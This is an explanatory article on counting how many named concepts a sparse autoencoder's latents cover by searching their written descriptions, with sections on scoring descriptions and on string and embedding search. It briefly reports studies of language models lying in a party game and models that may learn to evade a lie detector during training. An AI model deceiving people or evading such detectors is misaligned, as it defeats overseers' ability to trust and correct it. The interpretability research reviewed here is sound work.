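# Matching a list of concepts to sparse autoencoder latents by searching their written descriptions

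## What is being counted, and why descriptions are searched

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers attach to a larger model to read its internal activity. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and the model usually spreads any one idea over many units. An SAE rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name.

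One easy way to find out what an SAE has learned is to take a list of named concepts, search short written descriptions of the SAE's latents for each name, and count how many names appear. The result is the percentage of concepts found, and its meaning depends on details of how SAEs and their descriptions are produced.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Write $x$ for the activations of one token at one layer, a vector of $D$ numbers. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

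$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The output $z$ is the sparse code. It has $M$ entries, with $M$ usually much larger than $D$, but for any one token nearly all of them are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the code:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's activation space. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus the sum of the columns with nonzero entries in $z$, each scaled by its entry.

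A latent (many papers say "feature") is one of the $M$ entries together with its direction. It is active on a token when its entry is above zero. An SAE's dictionary is the full set of latents it has learned.

Training favors a small error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and a code with few active entries. Some designs penalize the size or number of active entries, and others keep only the $K$ largest. Training does not specify which concepts to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that sparsity should help anyway because a whole dataset spans many concepts but a single sentence contains very few, so giving each concept its own entry keeps few entries active. This often happens, but the training objective does not guarantee it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list known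 failures, including one concept splitting across several latents and two co-occurring concepts merging into a single latent.

### Why dictionaries differ so much in size

The people who train an SAE choose $M$, often as a multiple of $D$. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen family of language models, includes a dictionary of about 32,000 latents for a model with 2,048 activations per token, or 16 times as many latents as activations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open collections and lists widths from 16,000 to 256,000. The model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a set of SAEs for Google's open Gemma models, lists widths up to a million but recommends 64,000 or 256,000 for general use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and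 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

The main reason to use a larger dictionary is to capture rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that their larger dictionaries had latents for concepts that appear less often in the training text. They estimated that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working latents before it had one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Larger dictionaries also have more specific latents. A single "San Francisco" latent in their smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest.

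A dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many latents a search of descriptions can find. In the dictionary of 34 million latents, about 65% were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, so there is no text from which to describe them.

Even 16,000 latents are too many for a person to read through, so researchers use an explainer, a second language model that looks at each latent's activating examples (passages on which the latent is active) and writes a phrase or sentence about what they share. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, put the cost at about $200 per million latents. The count is based on these written descriptions.

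### The coverage count

A concept list is a set of named concepts, such as the chemical elements or a set of fraud techniques, that someone wants to check for in the dictionary. The term "concept" is used loosely. Peng and colleagues define it as a characteristic that an input either has or lacks, and specify it with a description in ordinary language. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) applies the term to anything from words that start with "anti-" to categories such as legal terminology. A list can mix these levels without changing how the count is calculated.

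A match is a decision that some latent's description names a listed concept. The match rule is the written standard behind that decision, and it fixes how specifically the description has to name the concept. Write $C$ for the concept list, $d_i$ for the description of latent $i$, and $R(d_i, c) = 1$ when $d_i$ passes the match rule for concept $c$. The coverage count, as a share of the list, is then

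$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[\,R(d_i, c) = 1 \text{ for at least one latent } i\,\big]$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. If 120 concepts on a list of 200 have at least one match, coverage is 60%.

The formula counts a concept if at least one latent matches it, so a concept with forty matching latents adds as much as a concept with one. Every concept is compared with every latent, so small error rates add up. If a match rule wrongly accepts a description only once in 100,000 comparisons, and the errors are independent, then with 65,536 latents a concept missing from the dictionary would still have about a 48% chance of at least one wrong match. Real errors cluster around certain descriptions, so the true figure will differ, but a rule that looks very strict on single comparisons can still be too loose for the count.

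### Two questions that run in opposite directions

Describing in words what a given latent responds to is a different task from finding which latents, if any, respond to a given concept. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, a paper on image generators, calls these tasks "feature → concept" and "concept → feature" and points out that the second is nontrivial even though a lot of work exists on the first.

Explainers write descriptions to answer the first question, so the descriptions are an imperfect fit for a coverage count, which searches them to answer the second. The explainer isn't given the concept list. It summarises in its own words what the passages it is given have in common, and nothing prompts it to mention a listed concept that is only part of the pattern. A description that leaves out a concept is therefore fairly weak evidence that the latent doesn't respond to it.

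According to Feldhus and Kopf, earlier methods tested parts of a model against a fixed set of concepts and so risked overlooking anything the model had learned that was not in the set. Free-form descriptions avoided that restriction, but a coverage count then compares them with a fixed set again. Checking a list is also a task where the concepts are known in advance, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are much stronger at tasks where the goal is to discover the concept.

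Public tools let users search for latents by description or by running the model. On its *Gemma-3-1B* page, Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with their descriptions, has a "Search Explanations" box for the first method and a "Search via Inference" box for the second. The site has not enabled inference search for that model, so visitors to that page can search only the descriptions.

### Searching sentences or measuring latents

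The main alternative to description search is to collect texts, label which ones contain the concept, run them all through the model and the SAE, and check whether any latent's activity separates the texts with the concept from the rest. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a latent scores a randomly chosen text with the concept higher than a randomly chosen one without it. A useless latent gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The formula above also works for this kind of coverage count, but the condition in the bracket becomes that at least one latent reaches some threshold on the labelled texts.

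Description search avoids the labelling. Probably its larger advantage is that the same set of descriptions can be used with any list. Someone who has counted chemical elements can then count fraud techniques without running the model again, whereas the labelled method needs new texts for every new concept.

That burden depends on where the texts come from. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, with users' tags as labels. They found it best to drop any tag with fewer than 50 occurrences, which rules out rare concepts. The tags were also incomplete, since someone who asks about PhD applications and mentions Europe in passing will often not add a "Europe" tag. Having a language model write the texts is far cheaper. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, did so for under $0.00006 per example, so the 144 training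 examples for each concept cost less than a cent. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to prefer descriptions, at least for a short list, although someone still has to check that the generated texts contain the concept.

Description search matches a concept to a latent using a written description of the latent, which may be wrong, without examining the latent's behaviour.

Wu and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much accuracy can be lost by choosing latents by their descriptions. They took their concepts from the published descriptions of the SAEs under test, 500 for each of four layers across two Gemma models, so each concept exactly matched some latent's description. On held-out texts with and without the concept, those latents averaged an AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead scored all the latents on the labelled training texts and kept the best one for each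 concept, the average rose to 0.917. So in many cases the SAE had a latent that tracked the concept well, but it wasn't the one whose description named the concept. Some of the gap may come from the test texts, because a model writing from a short description can drift from the narrow pattern that activates the latent. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the descriptions, which they say tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

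A description can also give a latent's topic correctly but omit its limits. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) studied latents from Gemma-3-27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose descriptions named a meaning rather than a surface form. When the same sentences appeared in Serbian, the latents failed to activate up to four times as often as on English rewordings, and nothing in their descriptions indicated this. Karne treats the size of the gap as an upper bound because the selection method favoured English and Russian.

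Testing latents on labelled data measures what they do, but it still has the "at least one" problem. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a labelled coverage count for SAEs trained on AlphaEarth, a model that turns satellite data into vectors. The trained SAEs covered between 111 and 146 of 159 classes at an AUROC threshold of 0.60. The raw vectors, without an SAE, covered 151, and an untrained dictionary with random weights covered as many as 120. Klotz and colleagues found the same problem with image models, where a larger dictionary raises the matching score because it offers more candidates. They subtract the score of an untrained SAE to allow for this.

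### False matches and misses

Relying on written descriptions leads to two kinds of error. A false match pairs a concept with a latent that does not represent it, which makes coverage look higher than it is. A miss occurs when the dictionary has a latent for a concept but the search does not find it, which makes coverage look lower than it is.

A false match could occur if a list includes "deception" and its author means lying by the model itself. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put language models in a party game where lying was the easiest way to win, and looked at latents with descriptions such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Any reasonable match rule would accept these latents, but they stayed inactive in most of the transcripts where the model lied. The paper presents its results as preliminary. The latents may still respond well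 to stories about betrayal, and they would be a good match if that was what the list's author meant by "deception".

A search can miss a concept because the latent's description words it differently. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and they label it "transit infrastructure". If a concept list has the entry "transport networks", the two phrases share no words, so a search for the exact terms would return nothing and the concept would be counted as absent.

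## Writing the descriptions and scoring their quality

A search can only find what the explainer wrote, and every step in producing a description loses some of what the latent does. Researchers also score descriptions for accuracy, but the usual scores mostly measure whether a description fits the passages on which a latent is active. A description that is far too broad can still fit those passages, so a high score is not enough reason to trust a match.

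### From neurons to latents

The method began with neurons, the individual units of a model. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. According to *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), they chose the five texts on which each neuron was most active. They listed the tokens one per line beside their activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of the pattern. To test the explanation, GPT-4 used it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a set of texts, a procedure they called simulation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

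Paulo and colleagues applied the same loop to SAE latents but replaced simulation with cheaper tests. They estimated that with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, simulation on 100 texts per latent would cost about $3,600 for 100,000 latents, while detection, one of the cheaper tests, would cost about $590. Their code became Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, and Neuronpedia runs its own version of the code.

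### What each step leaves out

The pipeline starts by running the model and its SAE over a large text sample and recording where each latent is active. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens of web text. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, on average 15% of a layer's latents were never active in that sample and 30% were active no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. Latents that go undescribed for lack of examples will tend to be those for rare concepts or for concepts from kinds of text missing from the sample. For a list of rare diseases, it therefore helps to know which corpus the examples came from.

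The description also depends on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, too short to show patterns that only emerge over a page. They compared using the strongest activating examples with sampling across all activation strengths, and either method can produce the worse description. One latent was active on words containing "buff". From the strongest examples alone, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. From a random sample, it also mentioned "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this longer description predicted the latent's activity better. A search for "Buffy" would find this latent only with the longer description. For another latent, the strongest examples led to a clear description about food and leftovers, while a random sample led to a vague one about prepositions, articles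 and words for possession or quantity, so a search for "food" would need the description from the strongest examples.

The choice matters less on average than these cases suggest, since the median detection score was 0.74 with random sampling and 0.72 with the strongest examples. But the strongest examples are unrepresentative of what a latent does. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who checked Delphi's descriptions by hand in a research project that began in autumn 2025, report that weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier.

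The explainer also has to be shown which words activate the latent. Current pipelines present each passage as ordinary text with the active tokens between double angle brackets, sometimes listing their strengths afterwards. This makes the explainer focus on the marked words and neglect their context. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Only "stop" is marked, so an explainer that ignores the context will write "the word 'stop'" and omit the condition that makes the latent distinctive. This is probably one reason descriptions dwell on individual tokens, as Wu and colleagues complain.

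Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer only activating passages, which don't show where the pattern ends. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which first appeared in December 2025, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated new descriptions from ten activating and ten non-activating texts per latent. They asked the explainer for the most specific and concise property that the activating texts shared and the others lacked, and told it to read the tokens before the marked ones as well. They then retrieved documents with a given property by first searching the descriptions for it. Relabelling all the latents improved retrieval on datasets that resembled the texts used to generate the new descriptions.

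It's hard to say how much of that gain came from the contrast texts, because the relabelling also changed the corpus. Contrast texts picked at random also do little to narrow a description. Ten random texts will rarely contain the word "stop", so they rarely show the explainer that a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Jiang and colleagues asked for one unified property where possible instead of a list, which makes descriptions tidier but makes the explainer more likely to omit a latent's second meaning.

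The prompt's style instructions also affect search. Paulo and colleagues asked the explainer for a concise account of what the examples have in common and discouraged it from listing important tokens. That suits a human reader, but a latent active on "helium", "neon" and "argon" may be described as "noble gases", and a search for the word "neon" will then miss it. Because explainers can choose their own wording, some researchers have tried structured description languages.

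The final description is a phrase or sentence about the input, but some latents are better described by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it. A standard explainer isn't given the model's output, so it is unlikely to write "reputation". Parkhamchuk and Payne put 7 of the 50 latents they checked in this group. In all, 19 of the 50 descriptions failed their criteria: these 7, another 7 that were too broad or too narrow, 3 that were unclear or long-winded, and 2 that were wrong. One of the wrong descriptions was "short substrings", for a latent that was active on tokens ending in "u".

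A finished description can be missing from the published set. Jiang and colleagues found 61,521 descriptions for the 65,536 latents in a dictionary from the company Goodfire, and suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed many harmful features. If so, counting dangerous concepts from the published descriptions would understate how many the SAE learned.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built a language model agent that investigates each latent by forming a hypothesis, writing test sentences, checking whether they activate the latent and revising its description. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, so describing 65,536 latents would cost roughly $26,000 to $111,000. Using a single prompt for each latent would cost about $13 in total at the rate Paulo and colleagues give. The agent did better on some latents where Delphi had failed, but its average scores were slightly lower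 than Delphi's. One prompt per latent is still the practical choice for whole dictionaries.

### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier, so a good one should let a reader tell which texts activate the latent. In detection scoring, a second language model, the scorer, reads the description and decides which of a set of texts activate the latent. A common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating texts it rejects, where guessing gives 0.5.

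Take the "stop" latent again, with ten activating texts, six containing "don't stop" and four "won't stop". Add ten non-activating texts, either random ones that never mention stopping or ones that contain "stop" in other settings, such as "bus stop". A scorer that applied each description perfectly would get these results:

| Description | Activating texts accepted | Score with random texts | Score with other "stop" texts |
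|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 6 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Contrast texts are usually random, in which case the description that is too broad gets a perfect score and only the narrow one loses points. Detection penalizes a broad description only when it is broad enough to fit ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using texts that activate similar latents as contrast texts instead.

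In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are right. Suppose five of the activating texts have "stop" marked and the other five have a wrong word marked. A scorer given the description "the word 'stop'" gets all ten right, so fuzzing also fails to show that the description is too broad. Fuzzing does catch descriptions that give the topic but not the trigger. "People refusing to give up" might do well on detection, but it barely helps the scorer decide which word the latent is active on.

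Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the description and every text into vectors, so it doesn't need a scorer that reasons about the text. The score is the AUROC of the similarities between the description and the texts. If two activating texts have similarities of 0.62 and 0.41 to the description, and two non-activating texts have 0.45 and 0.20, the activating text has the higher similarity in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. This method is the cheapest of the three, at about $50 per 100,000 latents, and the closest to a search by meaning, but it agrees least with people. Across 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.32 for embedding.

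The scores depend on the description. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median description scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while descriptions assigned at random scored 0.51 on both.

A worse description can still score higher than a better one. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers describe 27 latents using every tool on Neuronpedia. These descriptions averaged 58% on detection, while Delphi's averaged 85%. One latent was active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". Delphi's description mentioned only "so far" and scored 97.5%, while the human description covered all three phrases and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in a careful description confuse the scoring model. This is weak evidence because it comes from 27 latents and one scoring model, and Paulo and colleagues found that human and automated descriptions scored about the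 same. But a search for the concept "expressions meaning 'until now'" would probably work better with the lower-scoring human description.

A low score is also ambiguous because either the description or the latent may be at fault. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test the latent without using a description. They show a person or a model four texts that activate the latent and one intruder that doesn't, and ask which is the odd one out. Across 56 latents, people picked the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. If a latent does well on this test but badly on detection, its description probably needs to be rewritten.

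### FADE's four measures

Puri and colleagues built FADE to show how a description fails. Two of its measures, used together, distinguish descriptions that are too broad from ones that are too narrow.

Clarity starts from the description. A language model writes texts that express it, and the measure compares the latent's activations on those texts with its activations on random natural ones. Apart from ties, the formula is

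$$\text{clarity} = \lvert\, 2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1 \,\rvert$$

so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural texts. Puri and colleagues sample texts at different activation levels, have a language model rate how clearly each one expresses the description, and drop the borderline cases.

Purity uses those same rated texts but penalises strong activations on anything that doesn't fit the description. With the texts sorted from strongest to weakest activation, it is the average precision:

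$$\text{purity} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of texts above the $j$-th cut-off that fit the description, and $r_j$ is the share of all fitting texts that lie above it.

Faithfulness concerns the model's output. Puri and colleagues set the latent to various strengths while the model writes, and measure how often the result expresses the description. If $R_0$ is that share with the latent set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

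$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

Low clarity is the main sign that a description is too broad. One latent in the paper responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". A model asked for texts about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the latent. Responsiveness and purity stayed high, probably because natural texts that activate the latent do contain the word "belt". When a description is broader still, those two scores fall as well. A description that is too broad can also score high on clarity by chance. If a latent for "don't stop" is described as "stop", a model asked for texts with "stop" might happen to write "don't stop" every time.

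A description that is too narrow usually leaves clarity high and lowers purity. For example, a latent described as "'stop' after 'don't'" may also activate on "won't stop". Texts written from the description will all activate the latent. But if the four natural texts with the strongest activations alternate between "won't stop" and "don't stop", starting with "won't stop", only the second and fourth fit the description, and purity over those four is 0.5 instead of 1. The same happens when a latent has several unrelated meanings and the description gives only the main one.

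Puri and colleagues scored Neuronpedia's descriptions for a random sample of latents in two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. With 16,000 latents, average clarity was 0.43, responsiveness 0.67 and purity 0.60. With 65,000, clarity dropped to 0.29, while the other two fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely and that explainers have trouble describing the finer distinctions. Paulo and colleagues, however, found higher scores for larger dictionaries. The two studies used different models and explainers, but the choice of test could explain much of the disagreement, since a broad description of a narrow latent barely lowers the score when the contrast texts are random. Puri and colleagues' FADE result is more worrying for a coverage count, because people use larger dictionaries to look for specific concepts.

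Using a better model to write the descriptions helps somewhat. On the smaller dictionary, clarity averaged 0.61 with descriptions from GPT-4o and 0.39 with those from a very small Llama model. Increasing the number of example texts from 5 to 50 raised clarity only from 0.56 to 0.60.

### Checking the scores against experts

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) went through a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B. Each latent had one description from each of three explainers, and each description had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. Three experts, working independently for about two hours each, inspected latents that the system picked out as informative. A classifier trained on their judgements labelled the rest.

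The experts judged between 45% and 51% of latents to be "well explained". They judged another 43% to 46% to be active on a mixture of texts with no coherent pattern. Only 5% to 9% had a clear pattern that the explainers missed. If these figures are roughly right, better prompts would fix only a small part of the problem. Incoherent latents still get descriptions, and those descriptions can match a search.

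Scores alone were bad at identifying these incoherent latents. Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a rule that sorted latents by their scores, using a reference set of 233 latents that at least one expert had labelled by hand. The rule classified 58% of the incoherent latents as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. The rule used the system's default cut-off, an average score of 0.35, which looks lenient because guessing earns 0.5 on each score. A stricter cut-off would presumably have classified fewer incoherent latents as well explained.

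The totals for the whole dictionary are much less reliable than the hand judgements behind them. Each expert gave a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 latents, and a classifier extended these labels to other latents. Against the reference set, the hand labels reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, where every category has equal weight and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier's labels reached only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set is a difficult test for the classifier, because the system had picked many of those latents for being ambiguous. It also reflects one author's judgement, made with help from a language model. All three experts agreed that incoherent latents were the main failure, and this finding is more reliable than any of the percentages.

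### Shortcuts in the scoring data

A scorer could also do well for reasons unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. The activating texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation fell on the middle token, because the pipeline had cropped the texts around it. The wrongly marked texts almost never had a mark on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and accepted any text whose middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

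Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer the version. If the wrong marks are placed at random instead, the rule's score falls to 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969 because wrongly marked texts had more marks. Current Delphi has a similar flaw, since it always marks the same position in its non-activating texts. It also takes 10 of its 50 activating test examples from the set it showed the explainer.

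The older simulation data also contains a shortcut. The published file for each GPT-2 neuron lists the five texts that activate it most strongly first, and predicting activity on exactly those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not given that order, so it cannot have used this shortcut.

Chen found little sign that other scorers use the shortcuts. On the few fuzzing texts where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models mostly didn't follow it. In a test on 49 latents with another scoring model, scores were higher on the cropped texts than on naturally cut ones, but the ranking of latents was similar (a rank correlation of 0.73). Paulo and colleagues found near-chance scores for random descriptions, which also suggests that scorers use the descriptions they are given. So comparisons between latents in one pipeline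 may well still be valid. But a score such as 0.84 means little without the score of a shuffled description and of the best rule that ignores descriptions.

### What a high score is worth in a search

A high detection score is reasonable evidence that the text fits a latent's description when the latent is active, so a matched latent with a high score is a good candidate for the listed concept. The score is much weaker evidence that the latent will be active when the concept appears, and a coverage count depends on this.

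This gap is large because latents rarely activate. Suppose a latent is active in one text in a thousand, which is more often than most latents according to Paulo and colleagues. If its description fits 99% of the texts that activate it and 1% of the texts that don't, it gets a nearly perfect score of 0.99. In a million texts, the description fits 990 that activate the latent and 9,990 that don't, so only about 9% of the texts it fits activate the latent. A test with 100 non-activating texts would show about one error.

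If a latent is active only on "helium" but has the description "names of chemical elements", the description will score well because random contrast texts hardly ever mention an element. Under a loose match rule, every element on the list would then count as found, so one latent could produce dozens of apparent discoveries. A score for one latent also doesn't show whether many others share its description.

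Dropping every latent with a low score would remove some false matches, but it would also add misses. The "reputation" latent scored only 0.6 on detection, and the careful human description of "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored about the same. Scores are therefore more useful for choosing which matches to check first than for excluding latents from the search. A search for specific concepts should give more weight to the clarity score, where available, because a broad description can do well on the other scores.

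## Searching the descriptions for a named concept

A search takes a list of concepts and a table of each latent's number and description. For each concept, it returns the latents whose descriptions might name that concept. The usual methods are to look for particular strings, to compare the concept and the descriptions as vectors, or to have a language model read the descriptions.

| Method | Input for each concept | Main settings | Output |
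|---|---|---|---|
| String search | Names, synonyms and word stems | Capital letters; whole words or parts of words | Every description that contains one of the strings |
| Embedding search | A word or short query | Embedding model; how many results to keep, or a minimum similarity | A list of descriptions ranked by similarity |
| Model as reader | A question that states the match rule | Model; wording; descriptions per question | A yes, a no or a score for each description |

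Researchers have used all three, but the best-documented cases are in lie detection, exploration and safety training rather than coverage counts. Wrong matches do less harm there, because a lie detector can learn to ignore an irrelevant latent and a person exploring a dictionary can look at the next result. But in a coverage count, one wrong match is enough to record a missing concept as found.

### String search

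For each concept, the searcher lists its name, any alternative names, and stems, which are the letters that related words share. The stem "decept" matches "deception", "deceptive" and "deceptively". A program then returns every description that contains at least one of these strings.

The whole-word setting matters for short names. If a list of chemical elements includes tin, a search for "tin" anywhere in a word will return descriptions that mention "meeting", "writing" or "testing". Accepting only whole words fixes this, but then a stem no longer matches the longer words that contain it. A common compromise is to accept a string only at the start of a word, though "tin" still matches "tiny". No setting helps with the element lead, because a search for it also matches "lead singers of rock bands", where the same word has a different meaning.

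Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a model trained with the help of a lie detector becomes honest or learns to evade the detector. For one version of the detector, they used string search over the descriptions of existing SAE latents to select 1,598 that matched keywords related to deception. They summarised each latent's activity over a response by its maximum, minimum and mean. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input a weight, to separate deceptive responses from truthful ones.

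The published list has more than 90 strings. It mixes stems such as "Decept", "Verac" and "Perjur" with broader words such as "Trust", "Evidence", "Confirm" and "Juggle", so a latent described as "scientific evidence for a treatment" would match. It also includes opposites of deception, such as "Honest" and "Truth". The list has gaps too, since "Deceive", "Decept" and "Deceit" all fail to match "deceiving". If the program matches strings anywhere in a word, "lying" will also match "underlying".

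A broad list makes sense for a detector, because latents for honesty can help identify lies and the classifier can give useless latents a weight near zero. But many of these matches would be wrong in a coverage count, so 1,598 is a poor estimate of how many latents represent deception.

The resulting detector reached an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.993 for one trained directly on the model's activations. The gap remained when Cundy and Gleave trained both on only 300 examples. It's unclear how much of the gap came from selecting latents by keyword and how much from using an SAE at all.

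String search takes almost no compute, gives the same answer every time, and uses an exact list of strings that other people can check. It works best for distinctive names such as "ytterbium" and worst for concepts that an explainer could phrase in many ways. Longer synonym lists only partly solve that problem.

### Embedding search

An embedding search can find a description that shares no words with the concept. As in embedding scoring, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, and similar meanings usually give vectors that point in similar directions. The program embeds every description once and stores the results. It then embeds each concept and computes its cosine similarity to each description:

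$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the concept's vector and $d$ is the description's. The value is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program sorts the descriptions by this value and keeps either the top $k$ or all those above a threshold.

A top-20 cut-off always returns 20 descriptions, even if the dictionary has no latent for the concept, so counting every concept with a result would give 100% coverage. A threshold can return nothing, so a concept can be counted as absent. It can also return hundreds of descriptions for a concept with many related latents.

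Neuronpedia offers this kind of description search across more than 50 million latents and other vectors. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more elaborate tool for people who have a concept in mind but don't know which layer or latent to look at. The tool covers 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents each, or about 426,000 descriptions. It embeds the descriptions and the user's query with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

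To recommend a layer, ConceptViz pools all the descriptions and finds the 10, 100 and 1,000 most similar to the query. It ranks the layers by how many descriptions each contributes to each group, then averages the three ranks. This favours layers with many descriptions on the topic, so a layer with few could rank low even if one of them names the concept exactly.

The tool also uses GPT-4o to suggest better queries, because a single word is often ambiguous. Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which could mean a financial rate, a hobby or attention. In one demonstration, a user typed "plant" and accepted the suggestion "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". More descriptions then had high similarity to the query.

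That increase is hard to interpret. The new query specifies the meaning more precisely, but it also resembles the way explainers write, which alone could raise its similarity to descriptions on many subjects. It is broader than the original word too, so a description of farm machinery might now score well. Rewriting only some of the concepts in a coverage count would make the concepts' scores hard to compare.

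The user then opened a latent described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". One of its strongest activating examples used "plant" to mean a factory. ConceptViz is designed for this sort of checking, and lets users run their own texts to see whether the latent is active. Counting matches from the descriptions alone would have recorded this latent as a match for the botanical concept and missed that it also activates on the factory sense.

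*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a coverage count. Its tool searches Neuronpedia's descriptions for every concept in a list. One list had 1,448 concepts in categories such as mammals and food, and another had 1,683 academic subjects and subtopics. The dictionaries had about 65,000 latents for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. By default, the tool keeps any latent whose description has a similarity to the concept above 0.5, and a bar chart shows the number of "discovered concepts" in each layer.

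Yan and colleagues use the chart to help people choose a layer to explore, which doesn't require much accuracy. A concept counts as discovered once a description is similar enough to it, whether or not the description names it. The chart would also have a weakness as a coverage count, because the bars change when users move the similarity threshold.

### Relatedness and identity

In the same tool, a search for "fox" returned latents about Fox News in layer after layer. These matches look wrong if the listed concept was the animal, but they might be partly right. The nearest neighbouring latent was related to wolves, which suggests that the Fox News latents could also respond to the animal. Their descriptions mention only the broadcaster, so reading them isn't enough to find out.

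This sort of result is normal for embeddings. Developers mostly train embedding models for tasks such as document search, where a question should be close to a passage that answers it. Two texts can therefore be close because they share a topic, a setting or a word. For document search, "doctor" and "hospital" should be close, although they mean different things. Opposites such as "honesty" and "dishonesty" also tend to be close because people write about them in the same contexts.

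Jiang and colleagues used this property when looking for surprising pairs of latents that often activate in the same documents. To exclude obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs whose descriptions had a low cosine similarity, below 0.2 in one of their tests. The filter works because related concepts have similar vectors. For the same reason, a search for "dog" may return a latent for pets in general, and the reader cannot tell from a high similarity that the description is broader.

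### A language model as the reader

A language model can judge whether a description names a concept, which is what a coverage count requires. The searcher gives the model the concept, the description and the match rule, and usually asks for the answer in a fixed format such as JSON so that a program can tally the results. The model can use context to distinguish "Fox News" from "foxes and other wild canines", and it can recognise a paraphrase.

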